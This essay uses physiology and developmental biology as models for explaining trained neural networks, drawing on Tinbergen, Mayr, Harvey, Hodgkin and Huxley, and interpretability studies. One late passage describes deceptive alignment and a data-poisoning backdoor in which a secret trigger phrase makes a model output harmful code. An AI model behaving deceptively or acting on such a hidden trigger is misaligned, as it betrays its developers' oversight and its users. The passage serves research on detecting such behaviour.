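# Physiology and developmental biology as models for understanding trained neural networks

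## Two ways to explain an organism or a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, set by an automatic procedure called training rather than by a programmer. Researchers trying to understand trained networks have borrowed terms and methods from biology, which has two ways of explaining living things. A present-state explanation describes a system's current parts, what they do and how they fit together. Physiology, the study of how organs and tissues work, is the standard example. A historical explanation describes how the system came to have its parts, whether by evolution, by development from an egg or, for a network, by training. Physiologists have explained hearts and nerves with little knowledge of how they evolved or developed. Evolutionary developmental ("evo-devo") biologists, who study how development and evolution shape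 each other, reply that only history can explain some features of organisms. Neural network researchers have begun to have a similar disagreement.

### Four questions about a heart

The heart can be explained in several ways. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), sorted biological explanations into four questions, which apply to organs as well as behaviour. How does it work? A patch of cells in the wall of the right atrium fires regularly, the electrical signal spreads through the muscle, the chambers contract in turn, and valves stop blood from flowing backward. How does it develop? In the embryo, a simple tube forms, starts to beat, bends into a loop and grows internal walls that divide it into chambers. What is it good for? It keeps blood moving, without which the animal would soon die. How did it evolve? Fish have a heart with one atrium and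 one ventricle, and the ancestors of birds and of mammals separately evolved two of each.

Tinbergen called these causation, ontogeny (the development of the individual), survival value and evolution. As Taborsky (2014) recounts in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, Tinbergen took three of them from the biologist Julian Huxley and added ontogeny. He wanted ethologists to give all four equal attention, but most of them at the time worked on causation and thought survival value was beyond the reach of serious experiment. Tinbergen disagreed, and cited his own experiments on why gulls remove eggshells from the nest. The question "what is it good for?" is therefore partly about the present, and a biologist can answer that part by changing the trait and seeing how the animals fare. The four questions do overlap. Taborsky objects that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, so it cannot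 be an alternative to it, and that development has its own mechanisms, survival value and evolutionary history. Tinbergen had conceded as much when he called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and it works well as a checklist but badly as a theory.

The heart makes sounds that are useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, yet nobody thinks that making sounds is what a heart is for. The usual view among philosophers is that the sounds are not a function of the heart because they did nothing for our ancestors' fitness. In *In what sense does ‘nothing make sense except in the light of evolution’?*, Griffiths doubts that physiologists reason this way. They take organisms apart and find out by experiment what each part does, without testing hypotheses about its evolution. He still thinks that they need an evolutionary perspective, but one concerned with what a part now contributes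 to the organism's evolutionary prospects rather than with the past of its species.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Two years before Tinbergen's article, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had drawn a coarser division. Mayr (1961) asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate. A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day. Mayr called the day length and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, *proximate* causes. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution *ultimate* causes, which natural selection had built into the system over thousands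 of generations. Functional biologists, including physiologists, study proximate causes and ask "How?". Evolutionary biologists study ultimate causes and ask "Why?", in the sense of "how come?". Mayr thought a complete understanding required both, and that many quarrels over "the cause" of something had arisen because people had different kinds of cause in mind.

In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) grant that researchers can understand the physiology of migration without knowing which selection pressures favoured it, and vice versa, but they argue that migration is not typical. The peacock's tail evolves in response to peahens' preferences, and those preferences evolve in response to the tail. The ultimate explanation of the tail therefore includes the choices that living birds make, which are proximate causes.

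Mayr assigned development to the functional biologist, whose work includes every aspect of the "decoding" of the information in the DNA of a fertilised egg. His paper gives an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, but Gudernatsch showed that very young tadpoles, which cannot live on land, will grow legs when fed thyroid gland. The thyroid is a proximate cause of a step in development. Later writers kept this classification. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, illustrates it with a horse's hoof. In the traditional scheme, how the hoof develops and how it works in locomotion are both proximate questions, and only why it has a single toe is an ultimate one.

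Yet development is also a historical process. A veterinary surgeon can examine the mechanics of an adult hoof without having seen the embryo, which no longer exists. The distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is therefore not the same as the distinction between present and past, though biologists often treat them as one. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, complains that the terms now conflate two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. He would drop "ultimate cause" as ambiguous, and believes that Mayr himself stressed the first distinction. Scholl and Pigliucci (2014), in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, instead read Mayr as separating two types of process, the mechanisms at work in an individual and the evolutionary processes, chiefly selection, that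 explain why those mechanisms exist. Mayr assigned the study of embryos to functional biologists, which favours their reading.

By the 1980s Mayr was using this classification of development to argue that evolutionists did not have to explain development at all. According to Scholl and Pigliucci, that argument holds only if development supplies plentiful, fine-grained and undirected variation, so that selection alone determines the direction of evolution. Evo-devo researchers reject that assumption. Brown explains that, for them, an account of the single-toed hoof has to include both the advantage the animals gained and the developmental mechanisms that allowed the side toes to shrink.

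For a network, it is more useful to distinguish immediate causes from historical ones, which makes development, like evolution, a historical cause.

### What training does, with one attention head as the example

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large model has hundreds or thousands of parts called *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

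The network represents each word in the text by a list of numbers. The head's weights turn the current word's list into a "query" *q*, and each available word's list into a "key" *k* and a "value" *v*. The head multiplies the query with every key and gives word *j* a share proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in the query and the shares add up to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions and passes the sum on. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Ortega" and, a page later, reaches "Captain" again. In many language models, some head gives "Ortega" most of the total share because it followed "Captain" the first time, and so raises the probability that "Ortega" comes next. Researchers call such a head an induction head.

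To do this, an induction head usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each word with the identity of the word before it. The later head can then find "the word that came after Captain". A set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as this pair of heads, is called a *circuit*. To test whether a part matters, researchers remove or silence it, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. This is called *ablation*. If the model stops predicting "Ortega" when the head is ablated, the head contributed to that prediction. Physiologists have long tested glands and nerves in the same way.

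Nobody designed the head to behave in this way. At the start its weights are random. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* describes what follows as trillions of tiny tweaks, made while the model predicts the next word in sentences from a vast body of text. The *loss* is the error score that the tweaks reduce. For a single word it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next, and training works on the average over many words. If the model gave "Ortega" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that word is about 4.6 (in natural logarithms), and if it gave 0.5, about 0.7. *Gradient descent* changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With *w* for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for a small step size, each step replaces

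*w* by *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. In practice each step uses only a small sample of the text, hence the name "stochastic gradient descent". The procedure has no plan for an induction head. One forms, if it does, because small changes towards it keep lowering the loss.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training, and the *final weights* are the ones left when training ends. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed start with different weights and end with different final weights. A historical study of a network uses checkpoints and repeated runs. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra points out in the Quanta Magazine interview that companies rarely give outsiders intermediate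 checkpoints, and even more rarely give them access to a second run of a large model.

### The four questions for an attention head

Tinbergen's checklist carries over to the induction head, with one row in doubt.

| Question | What an answer would contain | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | How its queries and keys pick out the word after the earlier match | Final weights, ablation |
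| How does it develop? | The order in which this head and the earlier one took shape from random weights | Checkpoints |
| What is it good for? | How far it lowers the loss on text in which names and phrases recur | Loss with the head and without it |
| How did it evolve? | Unsettled: the course of training, or the line of earlier models and designs from which engineers arrived at this one | Checkpoints, or records of earlier models |

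Evolution assembles an animal's genetic programme over many generations, through selection among its ancestors, while development carries out that programme in each embryo over weeks or months. A single training run has no such division and can be compared to either process. If training resembles development, it is a proximate cause in Mayr's scheme, and two runs with different seeds are like two embryos of one species. If it resembles evolution, it is an ultimate cause, and the two runs are like separate lineages. An induction head found in both would then be an example of convergence, the independent origin of similar parts.

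Writers use both comparisons, sometimes in the same text. Chris Olah, in colah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]*, likens researchers who look inside networks to early anatomists, who described rich structure before they had principles to organise it. Distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers remind him of tissues, and components that specialise in a task remind him of brain regions or organs. He likens comparing several networks to comparative anatomy, and studying one network over the course of training to developmental anatomy. But in the same passage he describes training as a sample of "alien evolution", and he later compares features that form repeatedly in separately trained models to echolocation, which bats and dolphins evolved independently. He also imagines features competing within one network, as species compete for a niche. Olah presents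 all these analogies as speculation, and they are not evidence about networks until someone tests them. He says that his evolutionary section relies on popular books, and warns that he might not stand by the note on further thought.

Others have since taken up one comparison each. Saphra draws on evolutionary biology, and in the Quanta Magazine interview she distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, much as Mayr distinguished his two biologies. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a paper on the "biology" of a large language model, which examines a model that has finished training. In another 2025 paper, Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms during training, describes the "embryology" of a language model.

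### What history might be needed for

These researchers seek explanations for four different purposes, and a network's history may matter for only some of them.

1. *Describing a mechanism*: saying how the induction head finds "Ortega", as a physiologist says how a valve closes.
2. *Saying why it exists*: saying why the network has such a head at all, or has it in this layer and not another.
3. *Predicting untested behaviour*: saying what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried.
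4. *Carrying a finding over to another system*: concluding from the head in one network that a network with another seed, size or training text has one too, as physiologists reason from the heart of a rat to that of a human.

"Needed" also has a strong and a weak sense. An aim needs history in the strong sense if two systems that are identical today could call for different answers. Suppose two networks have the same design and exactly the same final weights, but one was trained in the usual way and the other's weights were typed in by hand from a printed list. Both networks compute the same output probabilities by the same steps for any input, but the explanation of why the induction head is there differs. An aim needs history in the weak sense if the final weights settle the answer, but researchers can't extract it from them with current methods and can with the help of checkpoints or training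 records. For which of the four aims is history needed, and in which sense?

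## Explaining how a system works from its present state

The two networks with identical weights are one case of a general argument, which applies just as well to hearts, nerves and engines. One premise is that a system's present state and present input fix what it does next, apart from chance. With *y* for the output, *s* for the state, *x* for the input and *h* for the history,

P(*y* | *s*, *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *s*, *x*).

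Explaining a system from its present state depends on two premises. The first is that an investigator who knows the state and the input gains nothing by also learning the history. The second is that the investigator can read the state. If both hold, the investigator can work out what the system will do without knowing its past.

The equation is close to true by definition, because any past event that still affects a system must have left a trace in its present state. For a language model, the state is the final weights, the input is all the text so far, and chance comes from a program drawing one token from the model's probabilities.

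Reading the state is harder. An investigator who cannot read it has to average over the states the system might be in, and give each one the weight that the history makes reasonable:

P(*y* | *x*, *h*) = Σₛ P(*y* | *s*, *x*) P(*s* | *h*).

A mechanic who cannot open an engine can use the car's mileage to estimate the wear inside. Once he has opened it and measured the wear on every part, he no longer needs the mileage to predict how it will run, because he has narrowed the engine's possible states to one. This argument applies only to predicting what a system will do, and the mechanic still could not explain why the engine has the parts it has.

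### The blood pumped in half an hour

Physicians before the seventeenth century mostly followed Galen, who had taught in the second century that the liver continually makes blood from food and the body uses it up. William Harvey refuted this view in *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628) by calculating how much blood leaves the heart in half an hour. He multiplied the amount expelled at each beat by the number of beats.

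Harvey had found more than two ounces of blood in the left ventricle of a dead body. He assumed that each beat expels only a fraction of what the ventricle holds, perhaps a quarter or as little as an eighth. He also assumed a thousand beats in half an hour, though he knew that some hearts make two, three or four thousand. If each beat expels one drachm, an eighth of an ounce, the heart expels 125 ounces in that half hour, or ten pounds five ounces in the twelve-ounce pounds he used. If each beat expels half an ounce, the total is forty-one pounds eight ounces.

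Harvey slightly overstated his result when he claimed that all these totals exceed the blood in the whole body. His lowest half-hour total for a human is less than four litres, and an adult has about five. For a sheep, he calculated three and a half pounds in half an hour, but he had measured up to four pounds of blood in the animal. His conclusion holds without that claim. He added that even if the heart took an hour or a day to pump these amounts, it would still pump more blood than the animal could replace from its food, so the same blood must be coming round again. His caution about the numbers made the argument stronger, since a resting adult's heart pumps about five litres a minute, some forty times his lowest estimate.

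Harvey supported his arithmetic with facts that any butcher could confirm. A butcher who cuts an ox's throat while its heart is still beating drains all its vessels in under a quarter of an hour, but if he waits until the heart has stopped, he can get out no more than half the blood. Harvey could not show how blood gets from the arteries into the veins. He inferred that a passage must exist, and Marcello Malpighi saw the connecting vessels through a microscope in 1661, after Harvey's death.

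Harvey's explanation of the adult heart does not depend on how the heart develops. Embryos appear throughout the book because, like fish and shrimp, they gave him simpler hearts to watch at work. He opened eggs in warm water on the fourth or fifth day and saw a red point, no bigger than the tip of a pin, that vanished at each contraction and reappeared. He described two passages that let blood bypass the lungs in the unborn child, an oval opening between the two sides of the heart and a canal from the pulmonary artery to the aorta. He thought that anatomists had gone wrong because the heart and lungs are so closely connected in adult humans that the route of the blood is hard to see. The route is obvious in a fish, which has one ventricle and no lungs, and nearly as obvious in an embryo. He also watched the heart beating inside a transparent shrimp from the Thames.

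A belief about origins did help Harvey arrive at the idea that blood circulates. He held that nature does nothing in vain, so the vessels at the heart had to be large for a purpose, and this was partly why he asked how much blood passes through them. The measurements support his conclusion whether or not the belief is true. He also asked why warm-blooded animals close the two passages after birth and send all their blood through the lungs. He guessed that the air cools the blood, but left the question for another treatise because his subject was how the heart moves and what it does.

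### A nerve impulse as a sum of currents

A rough inequality was enough for Harvey's argument. Three centuries later, two physiologists in Cambridge predicted the speed of a nerve impulse from measurements of the nerve's membrane.

An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's impulses. An impulse is a change of about a tenth of a volt in the voltage across the fibre's membrane, and it travels because the change in each stretch of membrane triggers the same change in the next. Impulses are hard to study because the voltage alters how easily ions cross the membrane while the ions that cross alter the voltage, all within a few milliseconds.

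The *voltage clamp* breaks this loop. The experimenters slide a long electrode down the inside of the axon, so that the whole stretch of membrane has the same voltage. A feedback circuit supplies whatever current is needed to hold that voltage at a value they choose. Because the voltage is constant, none of this current charges the membrane, so all of it must be crossing as ions. To find out which ions, the experimenters replace the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, which hardly crosses the membrane. The part of the current that disappears was carried by sodium. They used a squid axon because it is about half a millimetre across, wide enough to take the electrode.

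The clamp records had a clear pattern. When the experimenters made the inside of the fibre less negative, the membrane's conductance to sodium rose quickly and then fell again, although the voltage stayed where it was. Its conductance to potassium rose more slowly and stayed up. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put this into one equation for the current *I* through a square centimetre of membrane:

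*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₚ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₚ) + *g*ₛ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₛ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ).

Here *V* is the voltage measured from its resting value, and the subscripts p, s and l stand for potassium, sodium and leak.

- *C* d*V*/d*t* is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. Under the clamp it is zero.
- *g*ₚ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₚ) is the potassium current. *V*ₚ is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move either way, *g*ₚ is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for it, and *n*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of that conductance is open at the moment.
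- *g*ₛ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₛ) is the sodium current. It has two such variables because the sodium conductance rises and then falls: *m* goes up quickly, and *h* (no longer the history) comes down more slowly.
- *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ) is a small leak of chloride and other ions, with a constant conductance.

Because the potassium conductance is proportional to *n*⁴, a threefold rise in *n* increased it more than eightyfold in one recorded fibre. At rest, *n* was 0.315 and *n*⁴ was about 0.01, so with *g*ₚ at 24.3 units the conductance was 0.24. When the experimenters shifted the voltage by 100 millivolts, *n* settled at 0.953, *n*⁴ at about 0.82 and the conductance at 20.

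Each of the three variables follows a rule of the same form. For *n* it is

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*,

where *α* and *β* depend only on the voltage at that instant. The premise that the present state is enough is therefore built into the model: how *n* changes next depends on *n* and *V* now, however they came to have those values.

To predict the speed of an impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley added the current that flows along the inside of the fibre. They guessed a speed and worked through the equations in steps of a millisecond or less. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity, and if it was right, the voltage came back to rest after the impulse. This search gave a constant *K* of 10,470 per second. The speed then follows from the fibre's radius *a*, the resistance *R* of its contents and the membrane's capacity *C*:

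speed = √(*Ka* / 2*RC*) = √(10,470 × 0.0238 / (2 × 35.4 × 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 1,880 cm per second.

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted that the impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2, so the prediction was about 11 per cent too low. They had taken every constant for the sodium and potassium conductances from voltage-clamp recordings, in which no impulse travels, and had adjusted none of them to fit the result. The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right recovery time after it, but they overestimated the exchange of potassium, and Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain why.

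The ancestry of squid and the growth of the axon play no part in this explanation, but events of the last few milliseconds do matter. Three squid axons of the same build, all at exactly the resting voltage, illustrate the general argument. The first has been quiet, and a brief shock makes it fire. The second has just fired and its voltage is passing through the resting value on the way down, so the same shock has almost no effect. An experimenter has been holding the inside of the third more negative than usual and has just let go, and it fires without any shock. An observer who can measure only voltage needs to know each axon's recent past to predict what it will do, unless the observer also knows *n*, *m* and *h*. In the axon that has just fired, *n* is still high and *h* is still low, while in the one just released, *n* is low and *h* is high.

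Hodgkin and Huxley used one nerve fibre's history as a rough substitute for measurements of its state that nobody had taken. The fibre needed a displacement of about 15 millivolts to fire, whereas their calculation gave 6. They pointed out that it had been stored for five hours and was therefore not in quite the same state as the fibres they had based their equations on.

Hodgkin and Huxley were cautious in their claims about mechanism. They could interpret *n*⁴ as four particles that must all be in position before potassium can pass, each in position with probability *n*. But they had chosen the fourth power because it fitted well enough, and thought a fifth or sixth might have fitted better. They wrote that very different equations could probably have done as well, and that the success of their own was no evidence for the particles. They did think they had established that simple changes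 in permeability, driven by voltage, are enough to produce the impulse. Their measurements also ruled out their initial idea that a charged carrier molecule takes sodium across the membrane, because this would require a large outward current before the inward one, and the records showed none. Their equations predicted behaviour very well but described the mechanism only partially. Later research on ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass, filled in much of the rest, again by examining the membrane as it is.

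Griffiths gives an example from molecular biology. In 2002 Nahvi and colleagues found that a stretch of messenger RNA in the bacterium *E. coli* can regulate its own gene by binding a small molecule directly. Chemists already knew that such binding was possible, but this discovery showed that a living cell uses it. Nahvi and colleagues discuss evolution only to note that key elements of the switch have changed little over time, so the ability may be ancient. Their experiments established how the switch works without relying on that point.

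### A network that adds on a clock face

Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how thick their membrane was or what it was made of. Someone who studies a neural network and has its files has much more information. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and *activation*, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, rather than an inability to observe the network.

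In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues successfully explained how a small network works from its final weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists their study among those that extended such work from image models to language models. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. They trained it to do clock arithmetic, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. They used some of the possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest.

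The method they found in the weights treats each number as an angle. Take a clock with 7 hours instead of 113, and add 5 and 4, which should give 2. One hour is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 stands at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22.

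A similar rule gives the sine of the sum, about 0.97. The sine and cosine together give an angle of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2 on the clock. The trigonometry also handles the remainder, because a full turn around the circle returns to the start.

The network then turns the angle into an answer. It scores each candidate *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two coincide. With a single clock, the hours next to the correct one score almost as high as the correct one, so the network uses several clocks at once, on which the hand moves different distances for each hour. With one clock whose hand moves one mark per hour and another whose hand moves two, the scores for 5 + 4 are as follows.

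| Candidate answer | One mark per hour | Two marks per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Adding the second clock increases the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra clocks are needed more with 113 hours, because on a single clock that moves one mark per hour, the hours on either side of the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

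Nanda and colleagues established all this from the finished network. The network represents each number from 0 to 112 as a list of numbers. When they laid out these lists in order, the entries rose and fell like a mixture of a few waves, one for each clock. The network still added correctly when they deleted everything in its output except the part that came from those waves, and it failed when they deleted that part. Together with the trigonometric rule, these results explain the network from its present state, in a way a physiologist would recognise.

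During training, the network soon gave correct answers to the pairs it was trained on but kept failing on the others. Its score on these unseen pairs rose steeply much later, a delayed success that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during training and found that it gradually learned to add, although the scores alone suggest a sudden discovery. In the first of three phases, the network memorised its examples. In the second, the trigonometric circuit grew alongside the memorised answers, with little visible effect on the unseen pairs. In the third, a penalty on large weights, which was part of the training procedure, removed what was left of the memorising, and the score on unseen pairs jumped only then.

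Nobody could have made this discovery from the final weights. It explains how the network came to add by trigonometry, but it does not change the account of how the network adds. The researchers also needed to understand the finished mechanism to trace its development. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the network did with only the important waves and how well it did without them, and they knew which waves were important from having studied the final weights.

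### Tracing a finished language model

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for studying language models, which are much larger than a network that adds two numbers. This method also starts from a finished model. Besides attention heads, a language model contains blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, which process the numbers for each token separately and are very hard to interpret directly. The researchers train a substitute for these blocks, made of *features*, units that ideally each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of Texas. They replace the original blocks with the substitute, run a prompt through the model, and work out how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. They demonstrated the method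 on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

Anthropic's researchers then applied the method to one of the company's Claude models, without needing checkpoints from earlier in its training. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the Texas features had helped produce the original answer. The researchers also found circuits that seem to track whether the model has information about something.

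The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. For the rest, they could not give a satisfactory account of what the model was doing, even though they had every number it computed. Each graph traces the steps of the substitute, which imitates the original blocks only approximately, so the graph is a hypothesis about the real model. Testing it requires experiments on the model itself, like the California one.

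### Readable is not the same as understood

Reading a system's state does not by itself explain how the system works, whether it is a neural network or a microprocessor. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, illustrates this with a chip from the MOS 6502 family, which powered the Apple I and the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. From this they built a simulation accurate enough to play the original games. It gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of running time. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience.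 Engineers know how the chip works, so the results could be checked against the correct explanation.

One of the methods was the lesion, the biologist's version of ablation. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and started each game. Some transistors made no difference, some stopped all three games, and some stopped just one. Those in the last group perform simple operations such as adding binary digits, and just one game happened to depend on each of them. A neuroscientist who read these data like data from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. The lesion data were correct, but they did not lead to a description of how the chip processes information.

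The 2014 parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same criticism. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows to various parts and picks out those that no longer display video. All of these have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) traces the logic of controlled experiments to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations are alike in everything except one factor, and the effect occurs only where that factor is present, then the factor is at least part of the cause. To test an antibiotic, a biologist divides a culture of bacteria, adds the drug to one half and only the solvent to the other, and compares their growth. The inference depends on the halves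 being otherwise alike, so she stirs the culture well and divides it at the last moment. With a neural network, this condition can be met exactly, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same input twice and silence one attention head the second time, changing nothing else. But even a perfect test of this kind establishes only that a part makes a difference. A description of a mechanism must also cover what the part does and how it is organised with the others, and working that out requires a good hypothesis to test.

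The designers' drawings would have answered nearly every question about the chip. They are historical documents, but they would help because they describe the chip's parts in terms that an engineer understands. A new diagram of the same quality, drawn from the photographs, would be just as useful. A trained network has no such drawings, since nobody designed its circuits. It has checkpoints, but each is another list of numbers that is just as long and hard to read, so having a thousand of them does not automatically help a researcher who cannot make sense of one.

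Observations from earlier in training may still help if a circuit is simpler when it first appears, or if two parts that are tangled together in the trained network arose at different times. Whether either happens is an empirical question, and the general argument doesn't rule it out. The modular-addition study doesn't provide evidence for it, because the researchers understood the final weights before they analyzed training.

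Biologists have also observed things long before they understood them. Griffiths recalls that microscopists first observed sperm in 1678, and that for more than a century afterwards some naturalists took them for parasites or products of decay. Others accepted that sperm had a part in reproduction but thought they served to stir the fluid. Knowing how sperm had evolved might have made one of these guesses more plausible, but to choose between them, naturalists needed to experiment on living animals as they are and find out what happens when sperm are absent.

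### Inputs that nobody has tried

A researcher who knows a system's state completely can still be surprised by its behavior for another reason. The weights determine the network's output for every input, but the researcher has to run the network to find out what that output is. A computer can run the adding network on every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts, which is far too many to try.

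The sum over possible states allows for doubt about which state the system is in, but it assumes that anyone who knows the state can work out everything that follows from it. A researcher with a language model on her disk knows its state exactly but does not know most of the consequences, so the sum does not describe her ignorance. The general argument is still correct, in that nothing about the model's past could change what it will do with a given prompt. But this gives her no reason to ignore the past when deciding which prompts to try.

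Understanding a system's mechanism is one way to predict what it will do in untested cases. Someone who knows that a network adds by trigonometry can predict its output for pairs of numbers that nobody has tested, just as Hodgkin and Huxley could calculate an axon's response to a shock they had not given. Such predictions have limits. Hodgkin and Huxley restricted theirs to the short-term responses of an isolated squid axon, and noted that an axon that obeyed their equations would slowly run down, which happens to isolated axons but not to those in a living squid. The limits are harder to identify for a language model, because it might use one circuit on a thousand tested prompts and a different one on the next.

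Barez and colleagues regard this as a matter of safety. They argue that behavioural tests alone cannot reliably detect *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but is disposed to act differently later. They hope knowledge of internal mechanisms will help, but doubt whether present methods are good enough.

The training record can reveal behavior that is hard to find by studying the final model. Suppose someone secretly adds a few thousand documents to a model's training text in which an odd phrase is always followed by harmful computer code, and the model learns the pattern. The pattern is now in the final weights, but a tester who has only those weights could try prompts for years without hitting on the phrase, and with today's tools might well not find it by tracing circuits either. Someone who searches the training text could find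 it in an afternoon.

The tester needs history here in the weak sense, since a copy with hand-typed weights would respond to the phrase in exactly the same way. The documents alone don't show how the model will respond, because a model does not learn everything in its training text. To find out, the tester has to enter the phrase into the finished model and look at the output.

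## Two meanings of function

Physiologists say that the heart's valves are for stopping blood from flowing backward. If "for" refers partly to the past, we cannot learn everything about how a system works from its present state alone.

1. An account of a mechanism says what each part is for.
2. What a part is for depends on why it is there.
3. Why it is there is a historical fact.

If all three steps are true, even describing a mechanism requires history in the strong sense, and two networks with identical weights could have different mechanisms. Few people would deny that a part is present for historical reasons. They disagree about the other two steps, and the disagreement depends on the word "function", which has two meanings in biology.

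### What a part does, and why it is there

A part's *causal-role function* is what it contributes now to some capacity of the system that contains it. This account comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). The heart contributes to circulation by pumping blood, so pumping is its function in circulation. Ascribing a causal role requires naming the capacity first, and any effect will contribute to something. Cummins points out that the heart keeps the circulatory system from being silent, and that the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Heart sounds therefore have a causal role too, in making the chest audible through a stethoscope. Cummins thought that some of these analyses explain much more than others. The good ones break a capacity down into simpler abilities of a different kind, organised in a complex way. By this standard, explaining circulation by muscles that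 contract and valves that shut is much better than explaining a noisy chest by a noisy heart.

A part's *selected-effect function* is the past effect that explains why the part is there. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of hearts is to pump, and not to make sounds, because pumping is why hearts are there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later explained this in terms of natural selection. In *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan calls this kind of function a "proper function". Roughly, a part has a proper function if it was copied from earlier parts, if some effect of those earlier parts helped their line to survive, and if that effect made individuals with the relevant trait do better than actual competitors without it. Pumping meets these conditions, but heart sounds do not. A deaf ear has no causal role in hearing, but hearing is still its proper function, since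 it comes from a line of ears that lasted because they heard.

Griffiths illustrates the difference with the DNA sequence TATAAA, which can bind transcription factors, proteins that control the copying of genes into RNA. A stretch of DNA with this sequence has the causal role of binding these proteins if it binds them in the organism that carries it. It has the selected function of binding them if it evolved by natural selection because it bound them in that organism's ancestors.

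Cummins denied that what a part does can explain its presence, except in things that somebody made. He imagines a stone that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, where local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there. Cummins thought the same was true of organs. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out excess water. Some marine species also have one, even though their problem is too little water. Cummins argued that the vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in both, so its function can't be the reason. In his view, an organism has a vacuole because its genetic plan specifies one, and selection can eliminate organisms with bad plans but can't change the plans themselves.

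Millikan replies that the genetic plan is not the only cause. If an ancestor would have died without a trait, the trait helps explain why the descendant, and therefore its copy of the trait, exists. This seems right, and it is compatible with both definitions. Millikan grants that Cummins had a different aim, which was to explain how an organism's capacities work. If so, an account of a mechanism needs only causal roles, and the argument for history fails at its first step.

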